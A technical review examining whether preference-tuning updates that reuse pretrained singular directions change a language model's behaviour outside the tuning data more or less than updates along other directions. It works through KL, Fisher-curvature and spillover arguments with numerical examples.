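# Does reusing pretrained directions make preference tuning more or less conservative?

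## Preference tuning, pretrained directions and the meaning of "conservative"

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between answers, or scores that stand in for comparisons, to make some answers more likely and others less likely. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and usually some training on instructions as well. Developers use it to make a model more helpful, less harmful or better at doing what a user asks, and they usually hope the model's other abilities will stay the same.

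Tuning changes the model's weights, the matrices of numbers that turn each layer's input into its output. The base model is the model just before tuning, and it has often already been instruction-tuned. The update is the difference between the tuned weights and the base weights, and ΔW is the update to one matrix. An update can run along directions that a pretrained matrix already amplifies strongly, or along directions that it barely uses. It is unclear which choice leaves the rest of the model's behaviour closer to the base model's, as there are good arguments for both. The evidence is hard to compare because researchers use both "direction" and "close" in several senses.

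### How preference tuning works

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe in three steps. Developers first train the model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give that answer the higher score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

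average reward − β · KL(tuned ‖ reference)

The reference is normally the model at the start of this step, the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over answers drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

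KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the base model gives two answers 50% each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, KL(tuned ‖ base) is 0.37 and KL(base ‖ tuned) is 0.51. KL(tuned ‖ base) grows when the tuned model produces answers that were improbable before, and KL(base ‖ tuned) grows when it stops producing answers that were common before. The term "forward KL" is ambiguous. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses it for KL(base ‖ tuned), while *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for KL(tuned ‖ base).

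Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues used the closed-form solution of the objective above to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. That leaves a loss that developers can compute on each preference pair directly:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

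Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ the reference and σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. It depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

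SimPO, a method from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model too. Its reward is the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the preferred answer has to win by a margin γ:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

This loss does not penalise distance from the base model, but Meng and colleagues still found the KL on held-out preferred answers "reasonably small". They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. They also warn that, without a penalty, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. Whether a loss includes a KL term therefore does not reliably show how far a model has moved from its base.

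Much of the evidence about update directions comes from two related kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of fixed example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, for example to maths problems. RLVR usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the group's average reward is the baseline. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and three of eight answers are correct, each correct answer is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it. After rescaling, these differences determine how strongly training raises or lowers each answer's probability.

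Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the contrast between SFT and this sort of reinforcement learning to two differences. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own current answers (on-policy data) rather than outside answers, and it trains against bad answers, which SFT never does. DPO and SimPO fall between the two. They train against bad answers, but in their original form they learn from a fixed dataset. In some of their runs, however, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, which brings the data much closer to on-policy. A result about SFT or RLVR may well carry over to preference tuning, but this needs testing.

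### Singular vectors and low-rank updates

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which has the same direction and three times the length. It leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. These two results determine W completely, because every other input is a combination of these two.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a description for any matrix. It factors W as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the stretch factors, or singular values, from largest to smallest. The input and output directions generally differ, though they coincide in the toy matrix. The singular vectors with the largest singular values are called the leading, or principal, directions. In the toy matrix, the leading direction is (1, 1), with a singular value of 3, followed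 by (1, −1), with a singular value of 1. A matrix in a real language model has thousands of input and output directions.

The table compares three changes to W of the same size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The inputs have length 1.

| Update | Rows of ΔW | Size of ΔW | Rotation of the leading direction | Output change, input along (1, 1) | Output change, input along (1, −1) |
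|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the leading direction | (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0° | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strengthen the weak direction | (0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0° | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mix the two | (0.14, 0), (0, −0.14) | 0.2 | about 4° | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Strengthening the weak direction is the simplest case of an off-principal update, one that lies mostly outside the leading pretrained directions.

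Many preference-tuning experiments use low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a product BA of two thin trainable matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many directions the update can span, but not which ones, so a rank-one LoRA could learn to strengthen either direction in the table.

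The update ΔW also has its own singular vectors. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits ΔW into a head (its largest singular components) and a tail (the remainder). The head need not align with the leading directions of W. For example, when ΔW strengthens the weak direction of the toy matrix, its head is the direction in which W is weakest.

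### What counts as a pretrained direction

Leading singular vectors are the easiest pretrained directions to obtain, because computing them requires only the weights. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SVD as separating the directions a layer is sensitive to from the strength of its response. But a layer can be very sensitive to inputs it never receives.

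High-variance activation directions describe the inputs a weight matrix actually receives. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass between layers, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which they vary most over ordinary text. If nearly all inputs to the toy matrix ran along (1, −1), its leading singular direction would be almost unused. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that in attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, some subspaces hold little of the activations. Its analysis therefore weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it.

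*Dobi-SVD* (2025) reduced either a weight matrix or its output activations in Llama 2 7B to their top components, and found that reducing the activations did less damage. The two methods would give identical results if inputs were spread evenly over all directions.

The variance along a direction also doesn't measure its importance. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained models on two datasets in sequence and found that a linear probe could identify from their activations which dataset was more recent. That signal lay in low-variance directions, and the datasets overlapped completely on the two directions of highest variance.

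High-curvature directions are directions in weight space along which a small change sharply alters the model's loss or output probabilities. A common approximation, which *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) applies to language models, estimates a layer's curvature from the activations entering the layer and the gradients at its output. The layer's weight matrix affects both but does not appear in the formula, so a leading singular direction of that matrix does not necessarily have high curvature.

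Zhu and colleagues make an argument about curvature, but they measure weights because they think measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning. Their proxy is "principal weights", the individual entries that are largest after a low-rank reconstruction of the matrix, and they cite earlier work in which disturbing those entries sharply hurt reasoning. The proxy is reasonable but two steps removed from curvature, since it replaces curvature with singular structure and then directions with single entries.

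To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers average a model's activations on prompts that show the behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this "difference-in-means" method as widely used for traits such as refusal or sentiment. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations induces the behaviour. A behaviour can have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, with the vectors for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals because the model lacks an ability.

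A direction of this kind can partly capture preference itself. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that, for a single choice between two next tokens, the gap in log-probability is exactly linear in the model's final hidden state, along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. For whole answers, *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) averaged the difference between preferred and rejected answers over 1,000 samples. Steering with that vector cut the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but the paper concludes that one fixed vector has too little capacity for preferences that depend on context. Neither construction ties a preference direction to the leading singular vectors of any weight matrix, so preference tuning could strengthen a familiar behaviour through weight directions with some of the smallest singular values.

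### What counts as conservative

Distance in weights is the crudest measure. It can be a norm of ΔW or a count of the entries that changed, but the count can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning updates appeared sparse because the training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds tiny changes away. The same training in 32-bit precision produced equally good models with no sparsity.

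Subspace rotation compares the leading singular vectors before and after tuning, and the standard measure is the set of principal angles between the two top-k subspaces. As *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) explains, an angle near 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and an angle near 90° means that one of them nearly lacks it. Yu and colleagues instead compare the vectors by rank, first with first, second with second, and so on. This can mislead when two singular values change order. For example, adding 2.5 to the singular value of the toy matrix's weak direction makes that direction the leading one. The first vectors before and after are then at right angles, although neither direction has moved.

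Researchers study rotation because it might explain why models lose abilities during fine-tuning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) tests the hypothesis that SFT damages generalisation mainly by shifting key singular directions, and that changes in the singular values matter little. But a model's output can change substantially without any rotation. Strengthening the leading direction in the table rotates nothing, yet it changes the output for inputs along (1, 1) more than either alternative does.

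On-target KL directly measures how much tuning changes a model's outputs on prompts like those in the tuning data. It takes little compute and reflects the combined effect of all the weight changes on those outputs. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well several quantities predicted forgetting, the loss of abilities the tuning did not target. On-target KL(base ‖ tuned) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. They did not test subspace rotation. On-target KL is not a complete measure of conservatism, though, because successful tuning has to change answers on its own prompts.

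Off-target change, meaning change on all the other prompts, is what people ultimately care about. It is also the hardest to measure, since nobody can list everything a model could do before tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues use six public benchmarks as stand-ins for the skills their language models already had, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Some damage doesn't show up in accuracy scores. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects of RLVR such as less willingness to abstain, poorer calibration and drift in following instructions.

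"Conservative" here means causing little off-target change for a given gain in preference or reward. The definition includes the gain because a model that learned nothing would also cause no off-target change. Rafailov and colleagues therefore compared methods by their frontier of reward against KL, using 22 training runs with different settings, and they note that slightly more reward at much higher KL is not necessarily better. The same trade-off can appear within a single method. In one of Meng and colleagues' settings, lowering β raised both the KL and the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer. Restricting the update can also make a method look conservative just by slowing learning. When Zhu and colleagues confined RLVR to principal weights, KL from the base model rose slowly, and they interpreted this as a sign of blocked learning.

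Matching the gain is itself inexact, because two models with equal win rates may have learned rather different things. Meng and colleagues suspect that one of their benchmarks favours long answers, since a rival method that sometimes beat theirs on it produced answers about 50% longer.

### Two rival expectations

Reusing pretrained directions might make tuning more conservative. If tuning only strengthens or weakens existing directions, later layers keep receiving the kinds of signal they received before. Yu and colleagues provide the best support for this view. They took versions of BERT, a small language model, that had been tuned on sentence-classification tasks, and replaced the tuned singular vectors with the pretrained ones while keeping the tuned singular values. Performance hardly changed, whereas random vectors ruined it. They also built a tuning method that only reweights and recombines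 the leading pretrained directions, and it performed competitively on a standard set of language tasks with 0.2% of the parameters trainable. However, the substitution tests measured performance only on the tasks the models were tuned on, so they don't show whether other abilities were preserved. The models were also classifiers, tuned without preference data.

Reusing pretrained directions might instead amplify changes in behaviour, because many tasks share the leading directions. Strengthening one to make a model more polite may also strengthen it for arithmetic and translation. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that principal directions are the sensitive ones, and that updates in low-curvature directions avoid dramatic changes in behaviour. Their evidence comes mostly from RLVR on maths and code, but includes two preference-tuned models, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, both starting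 from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

Yu and colleagues swapped the top 30 singular vectors between models tuned for different tasks and saw no significant loss. This suggests that the leading directions are general enough to reuse safely. It equally suggests that many tasks depend on them, which is the premise of the worry about amplification.

Off-principal updates that stay in low-curvature directions could leave typical answers unchanged but still damage rare ones. Curvature is an average over data, so a direction with low curvature can still matter a great deal for a few prompts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, the weight components with the lowest curvature were the ones most likely to be used for reciting memorised training text verbatim.

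The two expectations can be tested by tuning the same base model twice on the same preferences, once inside the leading directions and once outside them, stopping both runs at the same preference gain, and comparing the off-target change. The run inside the leading directions should change less if reuse preserves and more if it amplifies. Measuring rotation instead would not distinguish the two expectations, because an update can keep every singular vector in place and still produce the larger change in outputs.

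## How a weight change becomes a change in outputs

Weight updates of the same size can change a model's outputs by different amounts, depending on which inputs the model receives and how strongly later layers respond to the change. For small updates, a short calculation accounts for both factors.

### A single layer

A linear layer turns an input x into Wx. The simplest update to it has rank one, ΔW = εuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and ε sets the size. The output then changes by

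ΔW x = εu(vᵀx)

vᵀx measures how far x extends along v, so v determines which inputs the update affects, and u determines the direction of the change in the output. If the inputs average to zero, the mean squared change in the output is ε² times the variance of the inputs along v. Two updates with ε = 0.1 both have a Frobenius norm of 0.1, but the mean squared change is 1 if the variance along v is 100 and 0.01 if it is 1.

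W does not appear in this result, so even an update along W's leading singular direction has little effect on the outputs if the inputs have only a small component along that direction.

In a larger update, each singular component of ΔW contributes its squared singular value times the input variance along its input direction, and the contributions add up because the output directions are perpendicular. The head of an update therefore may not account for most of the change in outputs. For example, a head with singular value 1 on an input direction of variance 0.01 contributes 0.01, while a tail component with singular value 0.2 on a direction of variance 1 contributes 0.04.

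Later layers can then amplify the change along u or damp it. Under the layer-wise curvature approximation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, the rank-one update moves the model's output distribution by a KL of about

½ε² (vᵀAv)(uᵀGu)

The matrix A holds the second moments of the layer's inputs, so vᵀAv is the input variance along v. The matrix G holds the second moments of the gradients at the layer's output, so uᵀGu measures how sensitive the model's final output is to a change along u. Even if the inputs vary a lot along v, an update that maps v to u has little effect when changes along u barely affect the final output.

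### The whole model

To treat every layer at once, place all the model's weights in one long vector and write Δ for the change to it. For small updates,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, one samples answers from the base model, takes the gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and averages the product of that gradient with its own transpose. This makes ΔᵀFΔ the mean squared change in the answers' log-probabilities, to first order, and the KL is about half of it. The curvature along a direction is the value of ΔᵀFΔ for a step of length 1.

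Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) prove the formula in *SAFE-DRIFT* with a Taylor expansion. The first-order term is zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so rises and falls in log-probability cancel on average under the base model. This leaves the second-order term, plus an error of at most a constant times the cube of the update's length. Halving the update divides the estimated KL by four and the limit on the error by eight.

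The formula becomes inaccurate for large updates, as the earlier example of a model that gives two answers 50% each shows. The model's curvature with respect to the log-odds of the first answer is 0.25. Raising the log-odds by 0.2 shifts the split to about 55% and 45%, and both the formula and the exact calculation give a KL of 0.0050, in either order of the two distributions. Raising the log-odds by 2.2 shifts the split to 90% and 10%. The formula then gives 0.60, while the exact KL is 0.37 or 0.51 depending on the order, which matters only for fairly large updates.

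F also depends on the prompts. The tuning prompts give an on-target F, and all other prompts give an off-target F, which can differ considerably. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate matrix for each skill, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical answers, because a model can lose one skill and keep the others.

### The least KL for a given gain

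Let g be the gradient of the average reward with respect to the weights, so that a small update raises the reward by about gᵀΔ. The cheapest way to gain Δr, in on-target KL, is to minimise ½ΔᵀFΔ subject to gᵀΔ = Δr. At the minimum FΔ must be a multiple of g, so Δ is a multiple of F⁻¹g, a direction known as the natural gradient. Choosing the multiple that delivers the required gain gives

Δ = Δr · F⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g)

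KL = Δr² / (2gᵀF⁻¹g)

*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra but fixes the KL and looks for the direction with the largest improvement, which is again the natural gradient. F is measured on general prompts. In this framework, full fine-tuning, LoRA and training only some layers differ in the directions they allow.

Confining an update to the leading pretrained directions, or to any other subspace, cannot lower the minimum on-target KL, because it only removes candidates from the minimisation. The restriction may still help a real training run, since ordinary optimisers seldom find the update that achieves this minimum.

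In an example model with two weight directions, the on-target F is diag(100, 1), so the first direction has a hundred times the curvature of the second. The reward gradient is g = (10, 1), and the required gain is 1. On all other prompts, the curvature is diag(100, 0.01), so the first direction affects outputs as much there as on the tuning prompts, while the second has little effect. The table compares five updates that all achieve the required gain.

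| Update | Δ | Length | On-target KL | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction only | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second direction only | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Least on-target KL | (0.05, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.126 |
| Plain gradient, along g | (0.099, 0.0099) | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Least off-target KL | (0.001, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.005 |

The approximation is imprecise at a KL of 0.5. If the required gain were 0.1, every KL in the table would be a hundred times smaller, and the ranking would stay the same.

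On the tuning prompts, neither direction alone has an advantage. The first has a hundred times the curvature, but it also raises the reward ten times faster, so it needs a step only a tenth as long for the same gain. Raising the reward by Δr along one direction alone produces a KL divergence of Δr²/2 divided by g²/F, where g is the reward gradient and F the curvature along that direction, and g²/F equals 1 for both directions. For a single prompt, g²/F is the variance of the reward times the squared correlation between an answer's reward and the change in its log-probability along the direction. A direction is therefore efficient if it raises the log-probability of answers in proportion to their reward, whether its curvature is high or low.

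The best mixture produces half as much KL as either direction alone because KL grows with the square of the step. A half step along each direction gives half the gain but adds only 0.125 of KL, a quarter of what a full step adds, so the total is 0.25.

The length column shows that weight distance can be a misleading measure of conservatism. The plain gradient gives the shortest of the five updates, but its off-target KL is about a hundred times that of the update along only the second direction, which is ten times longer.

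### Off-target use decides the answer

When a direction is used alone, its off-target KL is proportional to its off-target curvature divided by g², a ratio of 1 for the first direction and 0.01 for the second. Confining the update to the second direction doubles the on-target KL, from 0.25 to 0.5, but cuts the off-target KL from 0.126 to 0.005.

According to Jung and colleagues, the average rise in the probability of any set of undesirable answers is at most the square root of half the KL. An off-target KL of 0.5 therefore allows a rise of up to 50 percentage points, a KL of 0.126 allows up to 25 points, and a KL of 0.005 allows up to 5.

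But the ranking depends on the off-target curvature. If that curvature were 1 along both directions, the off-target change would be 0.005 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because the first needs a much shorter step. Reusing a strong direction would then be the conservative choice. This could happen if the strong direction were specific to prompts like those in the tuning data, for example in a model tuned on a narrow kind of request.

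*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* gives some reason to expect the less favourable pattern. It finds that the weight components with high average curvature are the ones that many data points share, so a direction with high curvature on the tuning prompts may well have high curvature on other prompts too. But a direction with low average curvature can still change the outputs on rare prompts. An off-target value of 0.01 could come from a curvature of 100 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. For a step of length 1, the formula then gives a KL of 50 on that one prompt. This is far too large for the formula to be accurate, but the answer would almost certainly change.

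The KL penalty in RLHF is computed only on the tuning prompts, so it does not resolve this. In the two-direction model, maximising reward minus β times KL with β = 2 gives exactly the mixture (0.05, 0.5), regardless of the curvature on other prompts. A larger β makes the update smaller but does not turn it away from directions that other abilities depend on.

The example also qualifies Zhu and colleagues' argument that a limit on KL favours low-curvature directions. They prove that a training step with a KL of at most K, along directions where the curvature is at least μ, has a length of at most about √(2K/μ). With K = 0.5, the longest step is about 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. But both steps earn the same reward, so the limit alone does not favour the second direction.

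A limit on KL affects how an update looks in weight space. In the best mixture, the second direction accounts for 99% of the update's squared length but only half the gain and half the on-target KL. If the high-curvature direction is also a leading singular direction, a researcher who examined only the weights would call this update almost entirely off-principal, even though half of its effect on the tuning prompts comes from the leading direction.

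### The approximation in real training

Jung and colleagues tested how well the quadratic formula predicts drift in supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Their method selects training examples so that the predicted off-target drift stays within a budget. Across budgets, the rank correlation between predicted drift and measured KL on held-out reference prompts was 0.97 for medical question answering and 0.67 for emotional-support dialogues.

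It is less clear whether the method was conservative for the gain it achieved. In the medical setting, it lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, compared with 6.9 for randomly selected data. But it gained only 1.5 points on the medical test, compared with 3.3, so it lost at least as much per point gained. A coding setting gives better evidence that the method was conservative, because the gains were almost equal (13.2 and 13.6 points) and a stereotype score changed by 0.15 instead of 0.54. However, that difference was smaller than the spread across three random seeds.

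Off-target change can also be beneficial. In the emotional-support setting, tuning raised scores on reference tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and such improvements count as drift under KL.

Yuan and colleagues found large differences in translation quality and forgetting between runs with about the same KL. They trained Qwen3-8B on translation pairs in more than 100 languages. LoRA reached a KL of 0.11, made translation worse and lowered the average score on general reasoning and coding tests by 7.7 points. Training the bottom four layers and then the top eight reached a KL of 0.12, improved translation by two to three points and left the general score almost unchanged. A "direction" in these experiments is a choice of layers, so the results don't identify which singular directions are safe. They do show that KL has to be checked against measured forgetting before it is used as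 a proxy for forgetting.

Distance in weights is no more reliable. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* describes models tuned on narrow tasks that were similarly far from the base model but differed in general performance.

The formula also describes a single small displacement, whereas preference tuning takes many steps. If T equal steps all point the same way, the total displacement is T times as long as one step and the KL is T² times as large. A hundred steps with a KL of 0.00001 each can then produce a total KL of 0.1, rather than the 0.001 you would get by adding them. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a general bound of this form, in which divergence from the pretrained starting point is at most T/2 times the sum of the curvature-weighted squared steps, with a correction if the curvature changes along the way. A limit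 on each step's KL, like the one Zhu and colleagues analyse, therefore still allows the final model to move far from its starting point. Jung and colleagues warn that their local analysis might fail for reinforcement learning, where updates can grow large.

Weight updates can also leave the subspace they started in. Springer and colleagues consider tuning whose first gradient has almost no component along the directions a skill depends on. As the weights move, the gradient changes and can turn towards those directions.

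In a toy example, suppose the tuning loss is −y − 0.1xy, training starts at (x, y) = (0, 0), and the KL on other prompts has curvature 100 along x and none along y. Gradient descent at first moves only along y, but as y grows, the xy term also moves x. After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about 0.05t², so the off-target KL is about 0.125t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Projecting every gradient onto the y-axis would prevent this KL here, but in a real network the sensitive directions can rotate during training.

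Springer and colleagues prove that this fourth-power growth occurs early in training when the loss couples the two sets of directions strongly enough. They could not measure the coupling in real models because doing so takes too much computation, but they found that the curvature for safe answers is concentrated in relatively few directions. They also computed a compressed version of ΔᵀFΔ for two small instruction-tuned models after fine-tuning on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, this score separated the datasets that damaged safety from the benign ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track the harm.

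### A lower bound on spillover

The minimum-KL formula gives the update with the smallest KL divergence, but an optimiser may not find it. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study the updates gradient descent makes when it fine-tunes a model on a few examples with a squared loss. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on another population of inputs, and prove a lower bound on it.

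The bound uses the Jacobian J_x, the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on input x with respect to the weights. The rows of the Jacobians for all the fine-tuning examples span the fine-tuning tangent space. Each gradient descent step is a combination of the current rows, so the weight change starts inside this space and stays close to it if the weights move little.

Awasthi and colleagues average J_xᵀJ_x over inputs from the other population to obtain a matrix K. For small updates, the spillover is ½ΔᵀKΔ. This is the earlier KL formula with K in place of the off-target Fisher matrix, and the two matrices are equal if the outputs are the means of Gaussian distributions with variance 1. The tangent-space overlap γ is the square root of the smallest value of vᵀKv among unit vectors v in the tangent space, so γ is large only if every direction available to training also affects outputs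 on the other population.

The theorem states that

spillover ≥ c · (γ‖r‖ / ασ)²

where ‖r‖ is the size of the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the largest singular value of their stacked Jacobian J, α is a scale factor on the outputs and c is a constant. A larger correction or a larger overlap forces more spillover.

The linear case with α = 1 contains the main idea:

1. Fitting the examples requires JΔ = −r. Since J stretches no vector by more than σ, the update must have a length of at least ‖r‖/σ.
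2. Gradient descent from the base weights converges to the shortest update that fits, and that update lies in the tangent space.
3. Within the tangent space, ΔᵀKΔ is at least γ²‖Δ‖². The spillover is therefore at least ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

If the output for one fine-tuning example, x = (0.6, 0.8), has to rise by 1, gradient descent finds the update (0.6, 0.8). The spillover is 0.18 if the other inputs have a mean square of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The update (0, 1.25) also fits the example perfectly and has a spillover of only 0.008, but gradient descent does not find it because it is longer. The theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent cannot avoid spillover, but a method that controls the update's direction could still avoid much of it.

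For nonlinear models, the proof must handle two more errors. The Jacobian changes as the weights move, which pushes the update slightly out of the original tangent space, and the outputs are not exactly linear in the weights. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors are small compared with the main term when the correction is small and the Jacobian varies smoothly. Under these conditions, called the "lazy" regime, a network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights.

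The researchers tested a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer. Each input was a sequence of five vectors with 80 dimensions. They pretrained each model on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B, with labels from a random teacher network. Then they shifted the labels of 8 to 100 examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples and measured how much its outputs changed on B.

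In one set of experiments, the vectors of each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared from none to all of their directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's average squared change on B rose from 0.0026 when no directions were shared to 0.1555 when all were, and the attention model's rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights made the attention model's weights move much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

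Another set kept the two populations' means equal and increased the variance of B, so that its inputs lay further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew with this distance, contrary to the intuition that distant inputs are safer. In the linear model this follows from the formula, because the same weight change produces a larger output change when the inputs are larger.

The experiments are better evidence that overlap causes spillover than they are a test of the bound's size. At 32 examples, the linear model's tangent space has 32 dimensions, but the inputs carry only 30 dimensions of signal (six from each of five vectors). The smallest overlap must therefore come mostly from noise in the inputs, even when the two populations share every direction. Awasthi and colleagues note that the smallest overlap can be tiny even when the average is not.

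This is also why the bound weakens as the dataset grows. Each new example can add a direction to the tangent space, and one direction that the other population barely uses is enough to bring γ close to zero. Spillover can still be large when γ is small, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap might explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, but they did not test any language models.

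### What a version for DPO would need

The theorem does not cover DPO's logistic loss. This loss depends on each preference pair only through a margin, which is β times the change in log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), so the tangent space would be the span of the gradients of this difference, with one vector per pair. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) used 6,000 pairs for each of two objectives on Llama 3.2 1B. Because 6,000 dimensions is far fewer than the model's about one billion weights, the data would count as "few examples" in the theorem's sense, but the smallest overlap among 6,000 directions could still be close to zero.

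The DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow, whereas a squared loss has a target that training can reach. A bound for DPO would therefore have to assume that training stops at some set of margins h. In a linearised model, the three steps above then apply with h/β in place of the error r. The off-target KL would be at least ½(γ‖h‖/βσ)², where γ is computed from the off-target Fisher matrix and σ from the gradients of the pairs.

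The linear approximation would have to hold all the way to those margins, which is doubtful. A margin of 1 requires the log-probability difference to shift by 10 when β is 0.1, and by 100 at Erdogan's setting of 0.01. These shifts are spread over the many tokens of two answers, but they may still be large.

Erdogan found that a version of DPO that trains only the linearised model produced better trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity than ordinary DPO, so the linearised model seems able to learn these preferences. But when Erdogan added increasingly large multiples of the ordinary DPO update for verbosity, helpfulness sometimes collapsed, which suggests that ordinary DPO updates do not behave linearly at that scale. Neither test measured off-target drift.

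The proof covers only plain gradient descent and relies on its updates staying near the tangent space. Language models are usually trained with variants of Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight and can take the update out of that space. Awasthi and colleagues used Adam in their experiments and found that spillover still correlated with overlap, so the mechanism probably also works with Adam.

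Even if all these conditions held, DPO could have much less overlap than supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers. In the two-direction model, suppose the gradient of the log-probability is (10, 1) for the preferred answer and (10, −1) for the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer would move the weights mostly along the first direction, which the other prompts depend on. DPO would move them along the difference between the two gradients, (0, 2), which has no component in that direction. This cancellation requires the two answers to have similar gradients along the shared directions, so it might well fail for pairs that differ in something as general as length or tone.

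## How few directions a preference update uses

If tuning changes a model along only a few directions, we might expect most of its behaviour to stay the same. Several groups have found that a few directions are enough for tuning. However, some groups count trainable parameters, while others count singular directions of ΔW or directions in activation space, and these counts can differ enormously for the same update.

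### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters with which tuning reaches a set share of full performance. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated it by training inside random subspaces:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers that start at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads z over all the weights. The researchers tried many values of d to find the smallest that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%.

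RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but training only 207 parameters was enough to reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases. Judging whether two questions were equivalent took 774. The smaller BERT-Base required 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. This number, called the intrinsic dimension, fell as pretraining went on and was generally lower for larger models. But both are yes-or-no tasks on which guessing gets about half the answers right, so 90% is a fairly easy threshold to reach. Neither task involved preference data.

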